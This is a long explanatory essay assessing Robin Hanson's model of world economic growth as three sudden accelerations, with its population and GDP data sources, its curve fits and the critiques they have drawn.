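# The three known sudden accelerations of world economic growth, and what their rarity implies

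## How growth over two million years is estimated

World product (gross world product, or GWP) is the value of everything produced in the world in a year. It has grown, with setbacks, for as long as there have been people. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) that its growth rate has jumped and stayed up only three times in about two million years: with the arrival of humans, with farming and with industry. Between those jumps, he argued, the growth rate was roughly constant.

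There are no measurements of world product for almost all of the last two million years, so economists have reconstructed it from guesses about population and an argument about income. Hanson's claim can be no more reliable than that reconstruction.

### Rates, doublings and jumps

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year. When that percentage stays the same every year, growth is exponential. The yearly increases get larger, but the doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double, stays constant. For slow growth, dividing 70 by the percentage gives a good estimate of the doubling time. At 30% a year the estimate is slightly too low, at 2.3 years instead of 2.6.

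| Growth per year | Doubling time | Where the rate belongs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003% | about 230,000 years | hunting and gathering, on Hanson's estimate |
| 0.08% | about 870 years | farming, on Hanson's estimate |
| 3% | about 23 years | roughly the modern world economy |
| 30% | 2.6 years | "explosive growth", which has no precedent at world scale |

At 0.08% a year, output rises by about 5% over a sixty-year life, too little for anyone to notice, but sixteenfold in 3,500 years. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, estimates that the world economy's last doubling before 2019 took nineteen years.

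Hanson calls a long period of roughly steady growth a growth mode. A transition to a faster mode counts as sudden if it takes much less time than one doubling in the old mode, so the threshold gets shorter as growth speeds up. A transition of five thousand years was sudden for hunters, whose economy needed some 230,000 years to double, but it would not have been for farmers, whose economy doubled much faster. A rise in the growth rate counts as sustained if it lasts through several doublings and does not reverse.

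### Why population stands in for output

World product equals the number of people times their average income. For most of history there is some evidence, however poor, of the number of people, but almost none of their income. Economists get around this with an argument that goes back to Thomas Malthus, who wrote around 1800. Suppose the farmers of a valley find a better way to grow wheat. At first everyone eats more. Better-fed parents raise more surviving children, the valley fills up, and each family works a smaller or poorer plot. Income per person falls back to where it was, but the population is now larger. In an economy that works this way, called Malthusian, output and population grow at nearly the same rate.

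Brad DeLong, the Berkeley economist whose series Hanson used, set out the evidence in a 2014 reprint of his estimates for Equitable Growth. With plenty of land and food, a pre-industrial population grows about 2.5% a year, doubling about once a generation, as European settlers in the Americas did. Between 5000 BC and 1345, the world's population grew by 0.07% a year. That is about one thirty-fifth of the rate human biology allows, and DeLong infers that people had barely enough to keep their numbers up. Evidence from burials is consistent with this. Men in pre-industrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches tall, compared with 69 today, and heights followed no consistent trend between the invention of farming and industrialization.

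Angus Maddison, who spent decades assembling historical income figures, reached a similar but less extreme result. In his estimates for the OECD's *The World Economy*, world population grew fourfold between 1000 and 1820, while income per person rose by about half. Output therefore doubled about 2.6 times, and population growth accounts for two of those doublings.

Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), written by an ancient historian, argues that much historical evidence contradicts DeLong's assumptions about income before 1800. The objection has some force, because slow population growth over six thousand years shows only that incomes were low on average, and some places could still have prospered for centuries. Such episodes matter little for the growth of total output over millennia, though. Doubling income per person doubles world product once, while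 by DeLong's figures population doubled nearly seven times between 10,000 BC and 1500.

### How DeLong built his series

In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998), DeLong tried to improve slightly on the assumption that income stayed flat. He took population from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer and income per person from 1820 onwards from Maddison, measured in 1990 international dollars, which correct for price differences between countries. Until the Second World War, income per person closely tracked population growth, with each extra percentage point of yearly population growth corresponding to $1,165 more income per person. The link weakened after the war because richer people began to have fewer children.

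DeLong reasoned that a convinced Malthusian would take this as a lasting relation between how well people eat and how fast their population grows. He therefore used the relation in reverse, to estimate income from population growth. If population grew by 0.1% a year in one period and not at all in another, his estimate of income per person is about $117 higher for the first. He then multiplied income per person by population to get world product. In his preferred version, the year 1 had 170 million people with $109 each, for a world product of $18.5 billion.

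| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person, preferred | World product, preferred ($ billions) | World product without the new-goods adjustment ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | $93 | 0.37 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 170 | $109 | 18.5 | 68.7 |
| 1500 | 425 | $138 | 58.7 | 217.6 |
| 1800 | 900 | $195 | 175 | 650 |
| 2000 | 6,272 | $6,539 | 41,017 | 38,282 |

The refinement hardly matters for the distant past. In a later version of his paper, Hanson (2000) points out that product can be inferred from population when income is near subsistence. He identifies roughly 1500 to 1850 as the difficult period, for which DeLong's line provides the missing estimates.

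The fitted line gives some odd results for earlier centuries. In Kremer's data, population stays at 360 million from 1200 to 1300, so the formula gives a fall in income from $124 in 1100 to $89 in 1300, and world product drops by a fifth. In another version DeLong published, which fixes income at $115 before 1500, world product rises by an eighth over the same two centuries. The line also fits poorly with evidence from the start of farming. DeLong reports that people of the Mesolithic, just before farming, were as tall as people are now and that farmers were six inches shorter, which suggests that farming made people poorer. But his fitted line shows income rising from $93 in 10,000 BC to $109 in 4000 BC, because population had started to grow faster.

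The adjustment in the table's last column affects Hanson's argument more than either of these. Maddison's method values past goods at recent prices and does not account for the appearance of new kinds of goods. DeLong estimated that three-quarters of today's spending goes on things that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied growth in income since 1800 by four, a step he called somewhat arbitrary. The adjustment leaves growth before 1800 unchanged but shortens the doubling time of world product between 1800 and 2000 from 34 years to 25. Hanson's third jump appears with or without the adjustment, but he used the adjusted series, so part of the jump's size comes from a judgement about what new goods are worth. For this reason, Newberry prefers the unadjusted series in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, a review of the available data.

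### Where the population figures come from

Income per person hardly changed before 1800, so estimates of earlier growth depend on population figures, and few populations were counted. Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BC to 1920 come mainly from the *Atlas of World Population History*, a 1978 Penguin book by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who made historical atlases for general readers. For the period before 10,000 BC, Kremer used estimates for three dates from a 1960 *Scientific American* article by Edward Deevey.

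Hanson replaced Deevey's numbers with two others: about ten thousand people two million years ago, from a 2000 survey of genetic evidence by Hawks and colleagues, and about half a million in 750,000 BC, from a 1984 estimate by Weiss. Geneticists estimate past populations by dating mutations in living people and working out how much each period contributed to the present gene pool. Newberry judges this method still too unreliable for questions of this size.

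Hanson's full series has 54 data points, but only three cover the whole hunting era: the two replacement points and the 4 million people of 10,000 BC. Roughly a third of DeLong's dates fall in 1850 or later. Growing from ten thousand people to 4 million takes 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years over 1.99 million years. This simple calculation gives the growth rate of the hunting mode, to within rounding. It is mostly an assumption that growth was steady over those two million years. Hawks and colleagues concluded only that they could not reject exponential growth on the genetic evidence.

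There are more estimates for the period after 10,000 BC, but not many more sources. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) tried to trace Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC. As far as he could tell, they all come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. A comparison table from the U.S. Census Bureau lists only one estimate each for 4000, 3000, 2000, 1000 and 500 BC.

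Different series for later dates do tend to agree, because their compilers copied one another. DeLong noticed the agreement but did not treat it as evidence that the series were accurate. Maddison relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the years 1 to 1500. HYDE, a widely used Dutch database, is nearly identical to McEvedy and Jones before the mid-twentieth century, according to Newberry, and Our World in Data's *Population* (2024) takes its continental totals before 1800 from HYDE. McEvedy and Jones themselves relied on work from the 1940s. For the period after 1650, Caldwell and Schindlmayr's *Historical Population Estimates* (2002) traces the whole consensus to a few authors, chiefly the statistician Walter Willcox.

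In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), the Yale economic historian Guinnane found that McEvedy and Jones often seem to have picked a round growth figure first and derived the population from it. They have the population exactly doubling between the years 1 and 1000 in 35% of countries. Elsewhere they estimated how many people a region could feed from the kind of economy it had, so using their figures to estimate economic growth is partly circular. Where good records exist, the atlas does badly over short spans. For example, it has the population of England and Wales growing by 0.26% a year between 1650 and 1700, when it shrank slightly according to a reconstruction from records of births and deaths.

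Guinnane quotes McEvedy and Jones defending their low figure for the year 1 on the ground that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that everyone expects. They therefore built into their data the steady growth that Hanson infers from it for the farming era. Growth may still have been steady, but a good fit between an exponential and these numbers is weak evidence that it was.

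### What an error of a factor of two does

In the Census Bureau's table, population estimates range from 1 to 10 million for 10,000 BC and from 170 to 400 million for the year 1. HYDE, in a passage Newberry reproduces, gives its uncertainty as 75% for the year 1 and 95% for 10,000 BC, and warns that these ranges are partly expert judgement. A margin of 75% either way makes the top of the range seven times the bottom.

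An error at one date distorts the growth rate on both sides of it, in opposite directions. Take Kremer's 4 million for 10,000 BC and 425 million for 1500 as given, and let only the figure for the year 1 vary:

| Population in the year 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BC to 1 | Growth per year, 1 to 1500 | What seems to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million (half) | 0.031% | 0.107% | growth more than tripled |
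| 170 million (Kremer) | 0.037% | 0.061% | growth rose by about 60% |
| 340 million (double) | 0.044% | 0.015% | growth fell by two-thirds |

The two rates are equal if the population in the year 1 was about 230 million, only 36% above Kremer's figure. Other published estimates are higher. The French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben gives 255 million and the United Nations 300 million. Their figures for the years 1 and 1500 imply that growth slowed slightly after the year 1. Whether growth accelerated *within* the farming era therefore depends on a population figure that nobody knows to within a factor of two. This question matters a great deal to the rival view that growth sped up continuously. Roodman, who has fitted the most elaborate statistical model to these data, conceded in a comment on Garfinkel's essay that the data are so bad that fancy mathematics may add little to arguing in words.

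Errors in the starting or final figure affect the estimated growth rate less over longer intervals. A factor-of-two error at one end shifts the yearly rate by 0.046 percentage points over 1,500 years, by 0.007 points over 10,000 years, and by almost nothing over two million. If the population in 10,000 BC was anywhere between 1 and 10 million, and Hanson's starting figure is kept, average growth from then until 1500 was still at least about a hundred times faster than before. After 1800, estimates rest on censuses rather than guesswork. No plausible error would therefore eliminate the large differences in average growth between hunting, farming and industrial times, but such errors could change the shape of the curve within the two earlier eras. The arrival of humans is a separate problem because the series begins there, leaving no earlier growth for comparison.

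### A different yardstick

World product is not the only thing one could track. Newberry finds two transitions in the history of population, at farming and at industry, but only one in the history of income per person, at industry. By income, ten thousand years of farming look like stagnation. DeLong, who built the income series, thinks this is the wrong way to look at them. DeLong, in *The False Calm Before Steam*, proposes an index of the world's technological capability instead:

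capability = income per person × √population

The square root of population is a compromise between two measures of progress. Income per person, which gives population an exponent of 0, understates progress. If the world supports twice as many people at the same income, it must have become more capable, since land and other resources have not doubled. World product gives population an exponent of 1 and overstates progress, because some of the extra output comes simply from having more people to work and think. DeLong uses the midpoint, an exponent of 1/2, but says he wouldn't defend that choice strongly. In a Malthusian economy with flat income, the index grows at half the rate of population.

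By this measure, the world of 1500 was about seven times as capable as that of 8000 BC, although income per person in DeLong's 1998 series rises by only 44% over the same period. The index also distinguishes three periods that would all look flat on a chart of income. It grows by 0.060% a year from 1000 BC to AD 150, by 0.007% from then until 800, and by 0.056% from 800 to 1500. DeLong calls these figures guesses rather than numbers, and they inherit every weakness of the population estimates.

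The index also changes the dates of the jumps. DeLong dates the great break to 1870, when growth in capability rises from about a third of a percent a year to at least 2.1%. That is a century after the usual date for the start of the industrial revolution. Growth in the first five thousand years of farming is only 0.005% a year, against 0.002% over the preceding forty thousand, and the clearer rise comes after 3000 BC with bronze and writing. Hunting and gathering no longer looks like a single period of steady growth. DeLong has capability growing at 0.009% a year from 73,000 to 48,000 BC, as humanity recovered from a population bottleneck, and then slowing to less than a quarter of that rate. Hanson's series has no data point between 750,000 and 10,000 BC, so it could not show such a change.

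## Fitting history as three steady growth rates

Hanson wanted to know how few steady growth rates it takes to reproduce the 54 points of his series. Economists already used exponentials to describe many single periods, such as the world economy of the last half century, the growth of the scientific literature, and the spread of humans before farming. A sequence of exponentials was an obvious way to model all of history, but as far as Hanson knew, nobody had fitted one. Joel Cohen had considered the idea for world population and rejected it without trying it on data.

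Hanson's paper changed as he revised it. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a mailing-list post, he announced a first version in which the economy of the past century doubled every 15 years. By March 2000, in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson, 2000), he was writing of "at least three" growth modes. The May 2000 text contains full tables of estimates for two models. The December 2000 abstract describes the same two models in rounder terms. Hanson writes there that each mode grew a hundred times faster than its predecessor, instead of over a hundred times, and gives the doubling time of a possible next mode in days instead of weeks.

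### Two sectors that never change speed

The simpler model adds exponentials together. Suppose an economy has an old sector of size 100 that grows 0.1% a year and a new sector of size 1 that grows 3% a year.

| Year | Old sector | New sector | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 0.13% |
| 80 | 108 | 11 | 119 | 0.36% |
| 160 | 117 | 113 | 230 | 1.5% |
| 240 | 127 | 1,205 | 1,332 | 2.7% |
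| 320 | 138 | 12,820 | 12,958 | 2.97% |

The sectors are equal in size after about 160 years. Each grows at a constant rate throughout, but the growth of total output speeds up within a few generations as the faster-growing sector, which was there from the start but too small to notice, overtakes the other. A historian with records of only total output would probably look for an event around year 160 that caused the change, although there was none.

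Hanson points out that many activities grow faster than the economy around them, but almost all slow down once the size of that economy limits them. In his reading of the history of world product, a new growth mode begins in the rare case where the fast activity keeps its pace and the rest of the economy comes to follow it.

### The two fits

Hanson chose the growth rates and starting sizes that minimised the squared differences between the logarithms of the model's values and the data. Using logarithms makes a 10% error count the same in 10,000 BC as in 2000. His second model replaces plain addition with a more flexible constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, which has an extra parameter, the power, for each transition.

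| Mode | Doubling time, sum | Largest term from | Doubling time, CES | Largest term from | CES power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
| No name | 58 years | 1730 | | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 | 0.094 |
| Average error | 1.8% | | 1.7% | | |

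The hunting growth rate is based on three population estimates, and the middle one depends on a choice of date. Weiss estimated half a million people for the whole span from 1,000,000 to 500,000 BC, and Hanson placed that figure at the midpoint, 750,000 BC. That date fits steady growth well, because the population doubles every 221,000 years before it and every 247,000 years after it. Placing the figure at 1,000,000 BC would instead imply that growth later slowed by almost half, and placing it at 500,000 BC would imply that growth sped up by about 60%.

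In the sum, the transition from farming to industry happens in two steps, in 1730 and 1903. Hanson could find no natural meaning for the 58-year mode between them and labeled it with question marks in his table. Three terms fit visibly much worse than four. He thought the extra term was needed because simple addition makes each transition too fast, and two fast transitions in a row can approximate a slow one.

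### What the CES power does

Call the outputs of the old and new sectors *x* and *y*. The CES combination is

total = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

where *a* is the power. With *a* = 1 this is ordinary addition. As *a* becomes very large, the total approaches whichever sector is bigger, and the switch from one growth rate to the other is instantaneous.

Suppose *x* grows at rate *g* and *y* at a faster rate *G*. Then xᵃ grows at *a* times *g*, and yᵃ at *a* times *G*. Their sum grows at an average of these two rates, weighted by size, and taking the power 1/*a* divides that average by *a* again. So

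growth of the total = (1 − w) × g + w × G, where w = yᵃ / (xᵃ + yᵃ)

Total growth is always a weighted average of the two rates, and only the weight *w* moves. The ratio w/(1 − w) equals (y/x)ᵃ, which itself grows exponentially, at the rate *a* × (*G* − *g*). If the sectors are equal in year *T*, then in year *t*

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(G − g)(t − T)))

This is the logistic curve, the S-shape familiar from epidemics. Its steepness is the power *a* times the gap between the two growth rates, so a smaller power makes the transition slower. For *w* to go from 10% to 90%, the ratio w/(1 − w) must rise 81-fold, which takes 4.39 / (a(G − g)) years. In the example above, with *a* = 1, it takes about 154 years.

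Hanson describes the case *a* = 0 as multiplication, in which the two growth rates add. Strictly, in the limit as *a* approaches zero, the weight stays at one half and total growth is the average of the two rates. His conclusion that the transition becomes infinitely slow still holds.

The power also describes how the sectors affect each other economically. If two sectors each produce 100 units, a power of 1 gives a total of 200. The power of 2.4 that Hanson estimates for farming gives 133, as one would expect if farmers and hunters compete for the same land and labour. A power below 1 makes the total larger than the sum of the parts. Hanson takes this to mean that the sectors help each other, as when better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied better techniques to farms.

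That story is sensible, but the estimated power goes far beyond it. At 0.094, 100 units of each sector combine into roughly 160,000. In 2020, when the two terms in the fit are equal, world product is about 1,600 times as large as either would be alone, so nearly all of the modern economy belongs to neither sector. Hanson warns against a literal reading for a related reason: if the new mode overtakes the old only in 2020, much of the economy outside farming must count as "old". The CES fit is best treated as a flexible way to draw a slow bend between two straight lines on a logarithmic chart. It no longer describes one sector outgrowing another, which is what made the plain sum easy to understand.

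### How long the passages last

With Hanson's estimates, the 10-to-90% passage to farming takes about 2,400 years, from roughly 6060 to 3650 BC, and the passage to industry takes about 430 years, from 1806 to 2234. The passage to farming was clearly sudden, since it took only about one-hundredth of the hunting economy's doubling time. The passage to industry takes almost half of the farming economy's doubling time, so whether it counts as sudden depends on how strict the definition is. Hanson has described the transitions as similarly sudden on his blog, Overcoming Bias, but the powers he estimated for them, 2.4 and 0.094, hardly support that.

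The long passage also means that, in the CES fit, the industrial acceleration is only half complete. The growth rates that follow from the two sets of estimates are nearly the same up to 1900 and then separate:

| Year | Growth per year, sum | Growth per year, CES |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1800 | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| 1900 | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| 2020 | 4.6% | 5.5% |
| 2100 | 4.6% | 7.7% |

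Hanson's data stop in 2000, so growth since then is a fair test of his fits. By Roodman's figures, world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year. The CES fit predicts a 2.7-fold increase over that period, and the sum predicts 2.4-fold. The comparison is slightly unfair to Hanson, because he fitted the version of DeLong's series that adds growth for new kinds of goods, and Roodman's figures include no such adjustment. If the adjustment had continued at its average rate from 1800 to 2000, the actual increase would be about 2.3-fold. The sum's prediction is then almost exactly right, and the CES prediction is still too high.

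There is also little evidence of the continuing rise that the CES fit requires. According to Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, income per person in the most advanced economies has grown at about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up and perhaps some sign of slowing down. World product could in principle still accelerate if population grew faster or poorer countries caught up, but population growth has halved since its peak in 1968.

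This affects the paper's best-known number, the claim that each mode grew a hundred times faster than the one before. In the CES fit, farming grew about 250 times faster than hunting, and industry about 140 times faster than farming. The second figure depends on a doubling time of 6.3 years, and the world economy has never doubled nearly that fast. The latest doubling took nineteen years, which makes industrial growth so far about 48 times faster than farming growth. The sum, with its 15-year doubling time, gives a factor of 57. A jump of around fiftyfold is still enormous, but the hundredfold claim for industry is partly a forecast that the first two decades of this century did not bear out.

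### Stopping the data in 1900

Hanson tested both models by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and projecting growth over the next hundred years. World product in his series rose 37-fold over the twentieth century. The four-term sum predicted a 35-fold rise, which is close for a curve fitted to such poor data, while the CES model predicted 22-fold. The CES model's estimate of the new doubling time changed only from 6.3 years to 6.4, but the date at which industry becomes the larger term moved from 2020 to 2060. Hanson concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates.

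He still preferred the CES model, which is simpler because it has three modes and no unexplained fourth term. That preference is hard to defend on predictive grounds, since the sum did better both for 1900 to 2000 and for the years after the paper appeared.

The test also begins late. By the estimates of the full sum, the 15-year term already made up about 44% of world product in 1900, so the data contained plenty of evidence of it. In 1700 it made up only about 0.04%. No one could have found so small a sector in DeLong's series, and a fit that stopped there would have had no basis for predicting twentieth-century growth. The success of the 1900 test therefore supports the idea that a mode, once visible, continues at a steady rate. The method could detect a further mode already growing in the economy only after that mode had become large enough to show in the data.

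### What the good fit is worth

Hanson also fitted a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate rises with the size of the economy. Its average error was 10%, compared with 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the CES combination, and it reached infinity in 2004. Part of the gap in error comes from the other two models' greater flexibility. The sum has eight adjustable numbers, a size and a growth rate for each of four terms. The CES combination also has eight, with three terms and two powers, while a simple hyperbola has at most three. Hanson reports that the CES fit has an 8.5% smaller total squared error than the sum, but he gives no test that penalizes extra parameters, and he judged the number of terms largely by eye.

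The percentages also make the fit look closer than it is. When the sum is rebuilt from Hanson's table, world product grows about 3.5-fold between the years 1 and 1500, compared with 3.2-fold in DeLong's preferred series, a difference of more than 10%. DeLong's series also falls by a fifth during the Middle Ages, which a sum of growing terms cannot do. The average error of under 2% is therefore presumably a percentage of the logarithm of world product, and the errors in world product itself would be much larger.

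Roodman raised a more basic difficulty in his comments on Garfinkel's essay, which is that any curve fits any data if one adds an error term without specifying how the errors behave. The usual assumption is that each error is independent of the next. When a curve has the wrong shape, its errors come in runs, too high for a while and then too low, so checking for runs tests the shape. Like nearly everyone else in this literature, Hanson specified no such error model. He did notice that his main errors came from fluctuations lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years. Many of his data points are a century or less apart, so the curve must often miss neighbouring points in the same direction. The 54 points therefore carry much less information than 54 independent points would, and a difference of 8.5% in squared error is too small to be decisive.

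A stronger check would be to simulate histories in which growth accelerates smoothly but suffers random setbacks, then fit Hanson's formula to them. If three or four modes also fit these histories well, the good fit to the real series would be no evidence that the modes exist.

Roodman also objects to what a sum of exponentials implies. In his technical paper *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) observes that if each term has grown at its own fixed rate since the series began, then the beginnings of farming and industry were already present among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. This is odd because, traced backwards, Hanson's industrial term shrinks to the output of a single subsistence worker by the early fifteenth century, and his farming term does so by about 23,500 BC. Before those dates, the formula describes sectors that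 produce less than one such worker.

Hanson could answer that the sum is meant to hold only once a sector exists, and he himself suggests that a new mode may need an economy of some minimum size before it can start. That is reasonable, but it is a different model from the one he fitted, and it leaves open what determines when a mode appears. Roodman objects more generally that the sum specifies growth as a function of the date, rather than explaining how the present state of the economy produces its next state. A sum of exponentials can be derived from a theory of that kind, using linear equations in which each sector's growth depends on the current size of all the sectors, but Hanson did not derive it that way.

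On the literal reading, industry grew out of a small sector that was always growing fast, so something in the eighteenth century should already have been doubling about every 15 years, while the economy as a whole took about a century to double. Hanson found a candidate in scientific journals, whose number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. But between 1650 and 1750 it doubled only about every 30 years, so even the best candidate did not grow at a steady rate. Hanson calls the match weak evidence.

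In the same comments, Roodman nonetheless finds it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes. He has also written a re-examination of the paper, *Revisiting Hanson's "Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes"*. Tamay Besiroglu of the research institute Epoch AI recommends it in the reading list for Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*.

### Two, three or four

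The three growth modes in Hanson's CES fit are separated by only two transitions, to farming and to industry. These are the only jumps for which his series includes growth both before and after. Roodman's technical paper likewise describes at least two marked accelerations in the last 10,000 years. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *A note on historical economic growth* lists three phases, before agriculture, after it, and since the industrial revolution, which also gives two transitions.

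To get a third jump, Hanson needed a slower growth rate from before the hunting economy, and he used the growth of animal brains. Since animals became common in the fossil record about 550 million years ago, the mass of the largest animal has doubled roughly every 70 million years, which means its 2/3 power has doubled every 105 million. The ratio of brain volume to the 2/3 power of body volume has doubled every 50 million years. Together, these two rates imply that the largest brain has doubled about every 34 million years. The hunting economy doubled some 150 times faster.

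The number looks like the other two, but it compares growth in world product, which is what people make, with growth in the brain volume of the largest-brained animal alive. Hanson acknowledges in his table notes that the growth of brains is not obviously a growth in world product. A reader of his blog asked what economic growth among non-human primates would be. One can still argue that the arrival of humans was a jump because nothing before it grew in the relevant sense, but then the figure for the size of the jump is not a measurement.

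Hanson counts three transitions between four modes, "from primates to foragers to farmers to industry". Including the start of the first mode, which could mean the spread of animals or the origin of life, makes four transitions, though earlier transitions have less to do with economics.

The number of accelerations also depends on the curve fitted to the data. Taken at face value, the four-term sum has three jumps within the measured period, because it counts the arrival of industry as two. Roodman credits François Meyer with perhaps the first law of accelerating development, in 1947. Meyer picked four upswings, in 4500 BC, 550 BC, 1100 and 1750. Philippon (2023) argues in *Additive Growth* that productivity, the output obtained from given amounts of labour and capital, rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. With that baseline, the breaks fall around 1650,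 1830 and 1930. Hanson's preferred model treats the last two as part of a single transition.

Farming and industry appear in almost every version of the fit, regardless of the formula used. The case for the arrival of humans has to rest on what is known about early people and their tools.

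## First case: the arrival of humans

Hanson gets his factor of about 150 for the first jump by dividing the doubling time of the largest animal brain size, 34 million years, by that of the human population, 230,000 years. No single quantity is known to have sped up by that factor. Nobody knows how fast the population of our ancestors grew before two million years ago, and human brain size never grew fast enough to double every 230,000 years.

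### Brains before, people after

The brain figures are based on a 1983 paper by the palaeontologist Dale Russell. Hanson multiplied Russell's separate records for body mass and relative brain size, but the same animal seldom held both. The largest dinosaurs had very small brains for their size, and humans are small compared with whales. The product is therefore a rough index of what evolution had achieved in bodies and brains together, and does not describe any animal that has existed.

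The maximum brain size can also rise without any general tendency towards bigger brains. If brain sizes drift up and down at random but cannot fall below some minimum, the largest tends to grow over time while most change little. *Intelligence's likelihood and evolutionary time frame* (Bogonovich 2011) proposes a quantitative test of a diffusion hypothesis for the growth of relative brain size. If drift explains the rise in the maximum, there was no "brain mode" comparable to the farming mode, in which each gain made the next possible.

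One can instead compare growth in brain size alone. Relative brain size in the human line roughly doubled over the last two million years, while doubling took 50 million years in the long-run record. This is a 25-fold acceleration in the same quantity, but it is probably inflated. The long-run average includes both bursts and pauses in evolution, while the last two million years of the human line are a burst chosen for its speed.

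Hanson's defence is that brain growth was the growth that mattered before humans, because an economy of human-like creatures could not exist until there was a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain. This makes brains a precondition for the economy, not an earlier, slower economy whose growth rate could be compared with the later one.

A better defense relies on population growth rather than brains. The population of an ordinary species rises until it fills its habitat and then fluctuates around a ceiling, so its growth rate over millions of years is close to zero. If the human population doubled eight or nine times in two million years, that was something new, however brains had been changing. This argument holds only if the human population really did keep growing.

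### Did human numbers grow steadily?

Geneticists describe ancient populations by their effective size, which is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose genetic variety by chance as fast as the real one did. The long-run effective size of the human line is only about ten thousand. In the 2000 survey that Hanson used, Hawks and colleagues asked whether so small a number could fit a population that had grown exponentially for two million years. They modelled a growing population, averaged its size over generations of 23 years and got about 64,000. They then divided by three, because the effective size of some living groups is about a third of the actual number of people, and got 21,000. An earlier estimate from one class of genetic marker was 17,500, which is close enough to be consistent with exponential growth.

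It was an easy test to pass. The average they used is the harmonic mean, in which small populations count most, because genetic variety lost in a few lean generations takes very long to return. For growth from *N*₀ people to a much larger number *N*₁, this average is approximately

*N*₀ × ln(*N*₁/*N*₀)

With 10,000 people at the start and 6 million at the end, the average is 10,000 × 6.4, or 64,000. Making the final population ten times larger raises the average by little more than a third. A constant population of 64,000 over two million years would have fit the genetic data equally well. University of Michigan's *Study puts 'Eve theory' of human evolution to rest* was therefore right to report only that the data "do not disprove" exponential growth. Hawks and colleagues thought the model too simple to describe population history in detail, since the archaeological record shows large fluctuations.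 Central and western Europe, for example, largely emptied several times.

The evidence for the starting figure of 10,000 people, which assumed that the human line began with a small, isolated group, has weakened since the survey. Hawks accepts in *What do we know about the ancestry of Homo erectus*, written 24 years later, that more recent events largely mask such old population changes in the genes of living people. The starting figure affects the average growth rate less than one might expect. If there were 100,000 people two million years ago instead of 10,000, the population still doubled about every 370,000 years on average.

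The claim that growth was steady is much less secure, because it depends on the estimates in between. Weiss got his half a million people by multiplying the area that archaeological sites cover by the density of recent hunter-gatherers, 0.28 people per square kilometre. In 1993, Harpending and colleagues used a lower density in a similar calculation for the same period and got as few as 125,000. Weiss also estimated 1.3 million people for the Middle Palaeolithic, roughly 300,000 to 45,000 years ago, which Hanson's series leaves out. Either using the lower estimate or adding the omitted one makes the growth unsteady, as the table shows. Its last row places the 1.3 million at 150,000 BC.

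| Population estimates | Doubling time, earlier stretch | Doubling time, later stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 in 2,000,000 BC; 500,000 in 750,000 BC; 4 million in 10,000 BC (Hanson) | 221,000 years | 247,000 years |
| The same, with 125,000 in 750,000 BC | 343,000 years | 148,000 years |
| 500,000 in 750,000 BC; 1.3 million in 150,000 BC; 4 million in 10,000 BC | 435,000 years | 86,000 years |

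Growth speeds up within the hunting era in both alternatives. None of these figures is reliable enough to establish that this happened, but the almost perfectly steady growth in the first row results from one choice among several.

A fixed density also means that the estimates can rise only when people occupy more land. If better tools let more people live on the same land, the estimates would not show the increase.

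The biggest challenge to steady growth came in 2023, when Hu and colleagues inferred from the genomes of living people that our ancestors shrank to about 1,280 breeding individuals some 930,000 years ago and stayed near that number for over 100,000 years. In 2000, Hawks had said it was certain that the species never became small again after its beginning. If Hu and colleagues are right, and if one person in three was a breeding individual, there were about 4,000 people some 813,000 years ago. To reach 4 million by 10,000 BC, the population would have had to double ten times, about once every 80,000 years. That is nearly three times Hanson's growth rate, and the growth would have begun more than a million years later than he estimates.

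Other geneticists doubt that the crash happened. Cousins and Durvasula reanalysed the evidence and found it insufficient to establish a severe bottleneck, and Deng, Nielsen and Song concluded that it was probably an artefact of the statistical method. Separately, the archaeologist Nick Ashton and the palaeoanthropologist Chris Stringer pointed out that people were living at sites in several parts of Africa and Eurasia during the supposed crash. A crash might therefore have hit only the group from which living people mainly descend, and world population could have been much larger. The bottleneck is too doubtful to refute steady growth. Serious methods can also produce such different results for the same period that there is reason not to rely on any single population figure.

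A population bottleneck would not contradict Hanson's claim. In his blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, he proposes that humanity's capacity grows smoothly, though rare disasters may temporarily disrupt its use. But population is almost the only evidence about capacity this far back, so allowing for such disruptions also makes his claim very hard to test. He concedes in the same post that the data on animals and foragers are "pretty poor".

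### Can the change be dated, and was it sudden?

Hanson observes in *The Growth Groove Game* that each transition, besides being sudden, took more than one doubling time of the new mode. By this standard, the arrival of humans could have taken anywhere from 230,000 years to a large part of 34 million years. Even the six or seven million years since the human line separated from that of chimpanzees would count as sudden. Almost any pace of human evolution would meet this standard, so meeting it is not evidence of a sudden change.

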